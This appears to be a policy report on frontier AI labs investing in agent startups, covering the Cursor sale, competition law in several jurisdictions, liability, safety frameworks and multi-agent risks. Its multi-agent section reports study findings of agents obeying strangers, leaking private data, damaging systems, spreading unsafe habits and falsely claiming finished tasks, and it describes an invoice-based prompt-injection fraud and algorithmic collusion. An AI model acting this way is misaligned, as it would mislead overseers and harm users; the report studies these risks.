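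SpaceX bought Cursor to get a coding agent that could compete with Claude Code and Codex, and it expected Cursor's data to improve its Grok models. A PitchBook analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) said the purchase was also defensive, because it ensured that no competitor would own Cursor.

Anysphere had $2.7 billion in cash at the end of January, so lack of money wasn't why it sold. It had said that a shortage of computing power limited how far it could scale its own models, and SpaceX had plenty of computing power. A seed investment helps a startup enter a market, but it can't pay for that much computing power.

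#### What became of the stake

The size of the fund's stake is not public, and it is not known whether the fund sold any shares before the takeover. Bloomberg's *Andreessen, Thrive Poised to Gain From SpaceX’s Cursor Bid* (2026) reported that the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz was the largest outside shareholder, with roughly 10 percent, so the fund presumably held less.

Anysphere's outstanding shares, including any that the fund still owned, turned into rights to receive about 389 million SpaceX shares. Each 1 percent of Anysphere's stock became rights to about 3.9 million SpaceX shares, worth about $530 million at the $136.20 price given in The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. That is three times the total the first fund raised from its investors.

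OpenAI put no money into the fund, so it would get none of that gain. If the fund, which has OpenAI's name, kept its shares, it may now own part of a company that competes with OpenAI.

#### OpenAI ends the supply contract

Two weeks after SpaceX took over Cursor, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor. It proposed November 12 as the shutoff date and withheld its next model, Astra. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that its contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of control. It said it didn't trust SpaceX to follow its terms because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It also cited Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

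That reason is plausible, since Cursor's new owner trains competing models and could misuse OpenAI's output to train them. But the cutoff also weakens a competitor of Codex, and no public evidence shows how much that mattered. OpenAI's statement doesn't mention Codex or the fund's investment.

The fund's old stake in Anysphere gave OpenAI almost no reason to compete less hard. Even a 10 percent stake would have become only about 0.3 percent of SpaceX.

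According to Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Cuts Cursor Off from its Models*, Cursor said OpenAI's models handled just 5 percent of its traffic, and Anthropic planned to add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. Cursor had good reason to play down the loss of OpenAI's models, which may have mattered a lot to some developers. But it still had Claude and the Grok models it had trained with SpaceX.

The change-of-control clause may matter more to other startups than the shares do. If a lab can cancel its contract when a competitor buys the startup, that competitor risks losing the model and will tend to offer less. The clause can discourage the same bidders that a right of first refusal would. It didn't stop SpaceX from paying $60 billion for Cursor, probably because Cursor could manage without OpenAI.

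#### How far one case goes

Cursor remained independent for less than three years after a lab-linked fund invested in it, and then sold itself to the owner of another lab. Lab-linked money therefore does not always make a startup dependent on that lab or lead to a sale to it, but a startup that takes a minority investment can still lose its independence.

Nobody knows what Cursor would have done without the fund. Several leading venture firms backed it later and might have supplied the first $8 million too. Cursor is also one of the fastest-growing startups ever, so it had options that most companies don't. A startup that failed because it relied on one lab for too long would get far less attention. Because OpenAI had no money in the fund, the case is also poor evidence of how a lab treats a company whose shares it owns directly.

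The sale may even have increased competition between labs. The Next Web notes that SpaceX's AI unit had few business customers before the sale, and Cursor gives it many. If OpenAI had bought Cursor instead, it would have combined two of the leading coding tools.

### What US law covers

SpaceX needed regulatory approval to buy Cursor. A lab that buys a few percent of a startup usually doesn't, but section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US merger law, still applies. It bans buying any part of a company's shares, however small, if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially.

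In 1957 the Supreme Court applied Section 7 of the Clayton Act to the chemical company du Pont, which owned 23 percent of General Motors and sold it paint and fabrics. Du Pont had bought the shares about 40 years earlier, so a stake that nobody challenges at first can still become illegal. Like a lab that invests in an agent startup, du Pont owned part of its customer. But General Motors was a huge buyer, and no agent startup accounts for a comparable part of demand for AI models.

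Section 7 exempts shares bought solely for investment, as long as the buyer doesn't use them to lessen competition. This exemption has no percentage limit. The better known 10 percent figure comes from a separate rule about notifying the authorities.

#### Pre-merger notification

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, the parties to a large deal must notify the FTC and the Justice Department and then normally wait 30 days. Since February 17, 2026, the basic threshold has been $133.9 million. For deals between that figure and $535.5 million, whether the parties must file also depends on the size of the companies. Above that range, they must file whatever their size, unless an exemption applies.

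The $133.9 million threshold applies to the total value of the voting shares that one buyer will hold after the deal, including any it already owned. Isara's round was $94 million, so OpenAI would have stayed below the threshold even if it had bought the entire round, assuming it held no large stake already. At a $650 million valuation, an investor would need about 20.6 percent of Isara to reach the threshold.

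An investor above the threshold can skip the notice if it will hold no more than 10 percent of the votes and doesn't intend to take part in the company's basic business decisions. US officials have long treated a board seat as a sign that the investor isn't passive. They take the same view of an investor that competes with the company. A lab that sells its own agents would therefore struggle to use this exemption for a large investment in an agent startup. Even if the lab did qualify, section 7 would still apply to the investment.

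SAFEs, convertible notes and non-voting shares don't count toward the threshold until they convert into voting shares, so a company can use them to invest billions of dollars without filing a notice. Control of a fund also affects which holdings count. A company entitled to at least half of a fund's profits counts as controlling it, so OpenAI would probably have to add its second fund's holdings to its own, while the first fund's holdings would stay separate.

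The threshold also leaves out many complete takeovers, because a lab can usually buy a startup worth less than $133.9 million without telling the authorities. A 2021 FTC study of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft identified 616 unreported deals worth at least $1 million each over ten years. Many were probably harmless, but the authorities had no routine chance to check.

#### Shared directors

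Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars a person from being a director or officer of two competing corporations. The authorities also apply it when one company places different people on the boards of two competitors. In 2026 it applies only if each corporation has more than about $54.4 million in capital and at least about $5.44 million in competing sales.

Isara had no product on the market when OpenAI invested, so OpenAI could have put one of its executives on Isara's board without breaking this rule. If Isara's sales in competition with OpenAI later grew large enough for the rule to apply, that executive would generally have a year to leave one of the two positions.

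Section 8 mentions directors and officers but not board observers. In January 2025 the FTC and the Justice Department told the court in Musk's case against OpenAI that companies shouldn't be able to avoid section 8 by calling someone an observer. The courts haven't settled whether section 8 covers observers.

#### Enforcement since 2025

The 2023 US merger guidelines cover minority stakes directly, and the FTC's new chair, Andrew Ferguson, kept them in force in February 2025. They describe three possible harms: the investor may influence the company, compete less hard against it, or learn its secrets. A firewall could reduce the sharing of secrets but would do nothing about the weaker competition.

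The authorities have had less success in obtaining information and remedies. A longer notification form, introduced in February 2025, required more detail about minority owners and overlapping directors, but a federal court in Texas struck it down a year later. In November 2025 the FTC lost its monopoly case over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, made more than ten years earlier, because the judge found that it had not shown that Meta still had a monopoly. The authorities may therefore find it hard to undo a startup takeover once the market has changed.

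### The UK's test of material influence

UK merger law covers weaker forms of influence than many other countries' laws. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can investigate a deal that gives an investor "material influence" over a company, meaning a real ability to affect its commercial policy without controlling it. The CMA normally presumes such influence above 25 percent of the votes and may look at any stake of 15 percent or more. It examines smaller stakes only in exceptional cases, for example if the investor has a board seat or important contracts with the company.

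The CMA can take minority stakes seriously. It investigated Amazon's purchase of 16 percent of the food delivery company Deliveroo for more than a year before approving it in August 2020. By contrast, it closed all four of its reviews of large AI partnerships without deciding whether they harmed competition.

| Partnership | Date of decision | Why the CMA stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | Microsoft's small investment and contracts didn't give it material influence |
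| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' combined market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had material influence from 2019 but had not moved up to control |

In the Amazon decision, the CMA did not settle whether Amazon had material influence. The Microsoft and OpenAI decision is the most revealing, because the CMA accepted that Microsoft, as an investor and supplier, could shape OpenAI's policy. But the CMA generally has only four months to act after a deal is completed and becomes public, so it was far too late to review the 2019 investment. It could have acted if Microsoft had later gained control of OpenAI, but it found that Microsoft had not.

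Besides material influence, the CMA needs a link to the UK market. Since January 2025 it can review a deal if the target has more than £100 million of UK sales, or if the two companies overlap and together supply at least 25 percent of some product. Under a new third test, one company must have at least a 33 percent share and £350 million of UK sales, and the other needs only some UK activity. That test could one day cover a large lab and a small startup that don't yet sell the same thing.

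The UK government, by contrast, replaced the CMA's chair in January 2025 as part of a drive for economic growth, and a year later it consulted on defining material influence more tightly. A narrower test would make it easier to predict which minority investments the CMA can review, but it could also exclude cases where a lab influences a startup mainly by supplying its model.

### The EU and Germany

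The European Commission reviews a merger only if the buyer gains control, alone or with others. A minority stake can give an investor control if it comes with a veto over the budget, the business plan or the choice of senior managers. Ordinary investor protections, such as a veto over new shares, aren't enough. In 2014 the Commission proposed extending its powers to some stakes that don't give control, but later dropped the idea. In 2024 it concluded that even Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI.

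EU cartel law has no such limit. In June 2025 the Commission fined the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo a total of €329 million. Delivery Hero had bought a minority stake in Glovo in 2018. The two then agreed not to hire each other's employees, exchanged sensitive information and divided up national markets. This was the first time the Commission penalized the anticompetitive use of a minority stake in a competitor.

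Delivery Hero's stake gave the companies regular contact and a view of each other's business, but the Commission punished them for how they used that access. A lab and a startup that agreed to stay out of each other's markets could break the same rules, however small the lab's stake was.

German merger law covers more minority stakes than EU merger law does. It applies to purchases of 25 percent or more of a company, and to smaller stakes that give the buyer a "material competitive influence". In 2008 the German competition authority blocked the purchase of a 13.75 percent stake in the copper producer Norddeutsche Affinerie. The buyer owned a competitor, and so few of the other shareholders attended meetings that it could have blocked important decisions.

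German merger review normally requires substantial sales in Germany. An alternative test covers deals worth more than €400 million if the target has significant operations there, so a deal for a valuable startup with little revenue can still be reviewed. In 2023 the German competition authority decided it couldn't review Microsoft's investments in OpenAI, because OpenAI had done too little business in Germany at the relevant time.

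### Could any authority review the Isara deal?

The table assumes that OpenAI bought less than 14.5 percent of Isara, as the round's size implies, and has no unusual rights that would give it control.

| Rule | What the rule requires | Does the Isara stake meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| US section 7 | A likely substantial loss of competition | Probably not, though no stake is too small to review |
| US notification | One buyer holding more than $133.9 million of voting shares | No |
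| US section 8 | A shared director or officer and enough competing sales | No, as Isara had no product to sell |
| UK merger control | Material influence and a sufficient link to the UK | Probably not |
| EU merger control | Control and large sales | No |
| German merger control | Material competitive influence and a sufficient link to Germany | Almost certainly not |

To win a section 7 case, the US authorities would have to define a market and predict how the stake would harm it. Isara had no customers, and many other companies were building multi-agent systems. The authorities would have a better case if Isara became a leading supplier and OpenAI used contract rights to stop it from using other labs' models.

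But if OpenAI bought the rest of Isara at the March valuation, it would hold $650 million of shares. That is above the threshold at which companies of any size must notify the US authorities and wait before closing a deal.

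## Who is responsible for the safety of agents built by a startup that a lab part-owns?

The startup that sells an agent is normally the first company held responsible for what the agent does. The lab that trained the agent's model has its own duties, mostly concerning catastrophic risks, whether or not it owns shares in the startup. A minority stake by itself adds almost no further responsibility.

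### Developer, builder and shareholder

Suppose a startup's agent pays a client's suppliers, and a fraudster hides instructions in an invoice that lead the agent to send him $3 million. The startup decided which accounts the agent could access and whether a person had to approve large payments. The client would normally claim against the startup under the contract between them.

The client might also blame the lab, because the lab trained the model and tested how well it resists hidden instructions. But the client has no contract with the lab, and US courts are often reluctant to make a company compensate a stranger for purely financial losses.

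A shareholder with 4 percent of the startup made none of these decisions. It can lose what it invested, but limited liability protects it from the client's claim. That protection doesn't cover the shareholder's own conduct. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a parent company could be liable for pollution at a subsidiary's plant if the parent had run the plant itself. By the same logic, a lab whose engineers designed the startup's payment controls might be liable for that work, even if the lab owned no shares.

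European consumers will soon have a stronger claim, because a revised EU directive extends product liability to software, including AI, for products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. An injured person can claim from the maker of a defective component as well as from the maker of the product, and a lab's model could count as a component. The directive doesn't compensate companies, so it wouldn't help the client that lost $3 million.

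### What the labs' safety frameworks cover

A lab's safety framework sets out its published rules for testing its models for dangerous abilities and responding to any it finds. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each wrote theirs for their own models, so the frameworks apply to a startup's agent only through the model it runs on.

OpenAI has two safety frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks model abilities that could cause severe harm, such as help with biological weapons. In May 2026, OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to meet Californian and European law. It names the two OpenAI companies responsible for compliance, one in the US and one in Ireland, but doesn't mention companies that OpenAI invests in. For models under EU law, it lists a riskier use of a model as a possible reason to update the model's safety report. A startup connecting 2,000 copies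 of the model might count as a riskier use, but OpenAI would have to know about it to update the report.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to testing agents that other companies might build. Its testers try to give a model the tools and computing time that outside developers are likely to give it, then measure what the whole system can do. These tests could reveal a danger common to many agents, but not that one startup had forgotten to limit its agent's payments.

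Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its "models and actions". An investment is an action, so Anthropic could discuss one in these reports, but the policy doesn't require it to. A designated officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. This review would clearly cover a large deployment partnership, but probably not a $1 million share purchase.

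If the startup builds on another lab's model, the investor's safety framework doesn't apply. Cursor became popular using Anthropic's model while a fund with OpenAI's name owned part of its maker, so the relevant framework was Anthropic's. An agent that runs on a model with downloadable weights may not be covered by any framework, depending on who trained the model.

Labs need outsiders to find faults before a release, but a startup with early access to a model might start using it for real customers before the lab has finished checking it. Google DeepMind may skip its full assessment before giving a model to a small number of trusted testers, if its reviewers judge the remaining risk acceptable. Google's AI Futures Fund offers startups early access to models, so some of its portfolio companies could be among those testers.

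### California's definition of an affiliate

California's frontier AI law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An agent startup that only buys API access trains no such model, so it has no duties under the law.

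A startup that only fine-tunes a lab's model is probably exempt, because the definition of a developer refers to computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". This case is slightly harder, though, because the operations count includes the original training as well as later changes, so even a lightly adjusted model could exceed the limit.

Most of the law's duties apply only to large developers, those whose revenue combined with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Affiliates are companies linked to the developer by control.

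The definition could matter a great deal to a startup that trained its own frontier model. Suppose the startup has $20 million in revenue, and a lab with billions in revenue owns 14 percent of it without controlling it. The startup must publish basic facts about the model and report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework. If the lab raised its stake to 60 percent and took control, the lab's revenue would count too. The startup would then have to publish a framework and summaries of its tests for catastrophic risk, and report regularly to the state on risks from using the model internally.

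The definitions don't specify what percentage amounts to control. A lab with a 30 percent stake and the right to appoint most of the directors might have control.

A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, but giving the model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. A portfolio company with early access could therefore test a model before the public saw any safety results. If the lab supplied the model mainly for use in the startup's product, the lab would have to publish the report.

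Incident reporting also depends heavily on what the lab knows. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. One type of incident occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that deceived only the startup or its customers wouldn't meet that test. The $3 million fraud wouldn't qualify either, because the law's definition of catastrophe requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

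The startup has to report such an incident only if it is itself a frontier developer, though anyone may report one voluntarily. The law's whistleblower protections also cover only employees of frontier developers, so an engineer at an agent startup who reported a dangerous system would have to rely on more general laws.

Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that the law doesn't make developers liable for harm further down the supply chain. The legislature did acknowledge in its findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

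### New York, and a possible federal law

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines an affiliate the same way California does. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident once they have reason to believe it happened. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but private citizens can't sue under the act.

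Two details could help a lab distance itself from a startup it part-owns. New York's RAISE Act lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) also quotes a memo in which the governor agreed that a developer may describe the limits of its knowledge if an "unaffiliated third party" modified its model. If "unaffiliated" follows the act's definition, the term covers a startup in which the lab holds an ordinary minority stake.

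*Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) reports that Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. Congress might replace all three laws. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

### The EU's split between models and systems

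The EU AI Act distinguishes general-purpose models from the AI systems that other companies build with them. Its rules for models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Labs must give the companies that build on their models enough documentation to understand what the models can and can't do. Developers of the most capable models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents.

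The startup is the system's provider, and its duties depend on what the agent is for. An agent that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan is high-risk. Forecasting gold prices for professional investors isn't a high-risk use. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, by up to 16 months for uses such as hiring.

A startup can take on a model developer's duties by changing a model substantially. Under the Commission's guidelines, the usual threshold is a change that takes a third of the computing power used to train the original. Selling shares to the lab does not change which rules apply.

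| Source of the duty | Lab as model developer | Startup as agent builder | Lab as minority shareholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports | None unless it trains a frontier model | None |
| New York, from January 2027 | Similar, with faster incident reports | None unless it trains a frontier model | None |
| EU AI Act, model rules since August 2025 | Documentation; risk assessment and incident reports for the most capable models | Depends on the agent's use | None |
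| Contract and negligence law | Possible claims over the model | The most direct claims | Normally none, except for its own conduct |

### What changes when thousands of agents interact

These rules mostly apply to one model or product at a time. Lewis Hammond and dozens of colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that groups of agents can fail even if each agent is safe on its own. They describe three kinds of failure: agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may end up in damaging conflict, and agents that are supposed to compete may collude.

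Errors can also build up as agents pass information along. In one of the report's experiments, AI models repeatedly rewrote news articles, each working from the previous version. The share of factual questions that could be answered correctly from the text fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent after eight rewrites. Even if each handoff preserves a fact 99 percent of the time, the fact survives 50 handoffs only about 61 percent of the time when nobody checks.

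How much this matters depends on how the agents are organized. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim et al., 2025) compared 180 combinations of models, tasks and team designs. Agents that worked separately, without checking one another, amplified errors 17.2 times relative to a single agent, while agents with a central coordinator amplified them 4.4 times.

Coordinated teams did about 81 percent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which is easy to divide into parts. Every type of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent on a planning task in which each step depended on the last. This is fairly good news for Isara, whose first customers would be investment firms. But the teams in the study were small, and nobody has shown that the results hold for 2,000 agents.

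In *Agents of Chaos*, an experiment published in February 2026, Natalie Shapira and colleagues gave AI agents email accounts, long-term memory, a chat server and the ability to run commands on a computer. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks using and attacking them. The paper describes 11 cases, including agents that obeyed strangers, leaked private information and damaged their own systems. Unsafe habits also spread from one agent to another, and in some cases agents reported finishing a task when they hadn't.

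The 11 cases show why blame can be hard to assign. If a stranger persuades one agent to do something unsafe and a second agent copies it, the second agent's owner may never have dealt with the stranger. The lab could have trained the model to be harder to persuade, the builder could have kept the agents apart, and the owner could have given their agent less access. The cases don't show how often such problems occur in normal use, because the researchers were looking for failures.

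Programs can collude without a secret agreement. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated traders that learned by trial and error. Without communicating, the programs learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have in full competition. These were simple learning programs in an artificial market, so the result is a reason to worry that AI agents could do the same, but it isn't evidence that they do.

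### When many investment firms use the same forecast

Agents from different companies can also make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined more than 350 models and found that, on one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 percent of the time. A second startup's forecast may therefore be a weaker check on the first than it seems, especially if both startups use the same lab's model.

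Suppose 30 investment firms each own $200 million of an asset, and each has a 5 percent chance of deciding to sell on a given day. If the firms decide independently, one or two sell on a typical day, and the chance that ten or more sell on the same day is about one in a million. If all 30 follow the same forecast, they all sell together on 5 percent of days, selling $6 billion each time. Average sales are $300 million a day in both cases.

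The gold market could absorb that, since well over $100 billion of gold is traded each day. But with a small company's shares or a thinly traded metal, the first sales would push the price down, and the system might treat the fall as confirmation of its forecast.

Something similar happened in August 2007, long before AI agents, when many funds that traded shares by computer lost heavily within days, though the wider market moved much less. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo simulated a typical strategy and found that it lost almost 7 percent in three days, then regained nearly 6 percent on the fourth. Their best explanation was that one large fund had sold in a hurry, which hurt others with similar holdings and made them sell too. The funds had arrived at similar strategies without sharing a forecaster.

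An investment firm is responsible for its own trades, no matter who supplies the forecast. EU firms that trade by algorithm must be able to cancel their orders immediately, and US brokers must check orders against preset limits. These controls apply to each firm separately, so all 30 firms in the example could stay within their limits and still crash the price together.

The frontier AI laws probably wouldn't cover such a crash. Under both states' laws, a catastrophe must involve a model that helps with certain weapons, escapes control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A bad forecast doesn't qualify, and New York's law explicitly doesn't count a fall in share value as property damage. Financial regulators would have to deal with the crash, and they would need to know which firms use the same system and which lab's model it runs on.

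### What agent developers disclose about safety

Customers who want to check an agent's safety usually find little published information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published by Leon Staufer and colleagues in February 2026, collected public information on 30 widely used agents. The developers of 25 agents had published no results from internal safety tests, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23.

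Only four agents had their own system card, a document describing how the developer tested the agent and the results. These were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, all made by frontier labs. Most of the other agents depended on models from the same three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The index records only what developers publish, so a developer that tests carefully but publishes nothing looks as bad as one that doesn't test. It also doesn't compare startups that have lab investors with those that don't. But the labs clearly know how to document an agent's safety, and most companies that build on their models either don't know how or choose not to.

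### Does a stake make agents safer or less safe?

Labs could pass this knowledge on to their portfolio companies, but there is no public evidence that those companies test their agents better than similar startups do. Menlo Ventures reports that at the first Anthology event, Anthropic's staff gave sessions on product development, its coding agent, building effective agents, and a standard for connecting models to tools. None of these four published topics was safety testing, although an engineer who explains what goes wrong with agents may well help make them safer.

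A stake could also make a lab more lenient when a startup breaks its usage rules. Suppose the lab earns $1 million a year from the startup's API use and owns 4 percent of the startup, which is worth $650 million. If cutting the startup off would destroy it, the stake raises the lab's potential loss from $1 million to $27 million. That is still tiny for a company like OpenAI, with a reported valuation of $1.25 trillion, so money alone is a weak reason for leniency. Personal ties may matter more, particularly if the founders used to work at the lab and its executives have publicly praised them.

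The idea that labs are more lenient with startups they part-own remains conjecture. No lab is known to have overlooked a violation because it owned shares in the startup. But labs don't publish figures comparing how they treat portfolio companies and other customers, so a pattern of leniency would be hard to see.

The third possibility is that a lab moves risky research to a startup with fewer legal duties. A large developer must report to California on catastrophic risks from the internal use of its models. If its researchers leave and run the same experiments at a startup through the developer's API, the work no longer counts as internal use, and the startup doesn't have to report it. A startup that trains its own frontier model would have some duties, but not the full set unless it was large.

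Isara fits this pattern only superficially. Zhang left OpenAI to work on large groups of agents, and OpenAI then invested. But Isara began in June 2025, three months before California's governor signed the law, and there is no sign that OpenAI wanted the work done elsewhere. Researchers have many ordinary reasons to start companies. A more worrying case would be a lab that stopped a project on safety grounds and then funded former employees to continue it, but no such case has come to light.

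### When a lab funds the companies that inspect its models

Anthropic's $1 million investment in Goodfire raises a different problem, because Goodfire's tools for looking inside AI models could help reveal whether a model has hidden goals. Menlo Ventures also lists Goodfire among its Anthology companies, so Goodfire has taken money from both Anthropic and one of its large shareholders.

Anthropic's investment in Goodfire is probably good for safety research. Few customers pay for tools like Goodfire's, and a lab's money can support work that ordinary investors would find too uncertain. The stake is also tiny, at 0.4 percent if the $50 million round bought a fifth of the company.

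The difficulty would arise if Goodfire judged Anthropic's models for the public. It isn't known to have done so, but Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviews of its risk reports, and companies with Goodfire's skills are natural candidates. Under the policy, neither the reviewing organization, the people who do the review, nor anyone above them in the organization may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The policy also discourages using teams whose success depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

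The specific bans cover reviewers who own part of Anthropic, but not reviewers that Anthropic partly owns. A more general requirement that reviewers have no conflicts of interest might exclude such a company, but someone would have to judge whether it does. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, must approve the choice of reviewer. Anthropic gave the Trust this power in April (Anthropic, 2026).

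Financial auditors face a clearer rule. Under SEC regulations, an accounting firm isn't independent if the company it audits has any direct investment in it, however small. The firm can't invest in that company either. If Goodfire were an accounting firm, Anthropic's $1 million investment would disqualify it from auditing Anthropic.

Anthropic could easily copy that rule by adding a sentence that bars any reviewer in which it, its executives or its large shareholders hold a stake. But few people can do this work, and many of them have worked for a lab or taken its money. A temporary exception with full disclosure would be reasonable, but it should end once there are enough independent reviewers.

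A lab can also put pressure on an AI reviewer without an ownership tie. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, doesn't accept payment from labs for its evaluations, but it still depends on them for access to the models. A lab that dislikes a critical report can give its next model to another evaluator. An independence rule for AI reviewers would therefore need to protect their access as well as ban investments.

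A lab can also buy a company that tests the security of AI agents, as OpenAI did with Promptfoo. A startup that uses Promptfoo to check an agent built on OpenAI's model now relies on OpenAI for both the model and the test. Much of Promptfoo's code is public, so outsiders can at least see what it tests for.

### Safety terms in an investment contract

A lab could use its investment to require safer agents. The contract might require the startup to run agreed tests before giving an agent a new power, such as moving money. It might also require the startup to report serious incidents to the lab and pay for an outside evaluation every year. At $200,000, an invented but plausible figure, an evaluation would cost about 0.2 percent of a funding round the size of Isara's.

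The lab could put the same terms in its API contract, where they would be easier to enforce. It can suspend API access after a violation, but it can't easily take back money it has invested. An API contract would also cover every customer, including those the lab hasn't invested in. But an investment contract can still apply if the startup switches to another lab's model.

California's law requires a developer to report a critical incident after discovering it. A lab that requires a startup to report incidents will discover more of them, so the contract could create duties that the shares alone did not. The prospect of these extra duties may tempt the lab's lawyers to ask for less information, but it is also the best reason for a regulator to want reporting clauses.

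The startup has its own reason to be cautious about giving the lab detailed incident reports, because the lab is a possible competitor and would learn where the startup's agent fails. The startup could send the full report to an outside evaluator and give the lab only the details needed to fix the model.

No investment contract between a frontier lab and an agent startup is public, so outsiders can't tell whether any contain safety terms. The closest known example comes from Microsoft's much larger investment in OpenAI. The two companies had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used the model, then confirmed it.

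In late 2023, more than 35 venture firms, including General Catalyst, signed voluntary commitments on responsible AI drawn up by the nonprofit Responsible Innovation Labs. The commitments encourage startups to assess risks and test their products, but don't contractually require them to.

Other kinds of investors have shown that binding terms can work with a minority stake. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for investing in private companies, usually buys less than a fifth of a company. It still writes environmental and safety standards into its contracts and requires companies to report serious accidents promptly. Those companies often have few other sources of long-term money, whereas a popular agent startup can choose among investors. A lab with 2 percent of such a startup probably couldn't impose these terms alone, but a lead investor could include them in the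 terms for the whole round.
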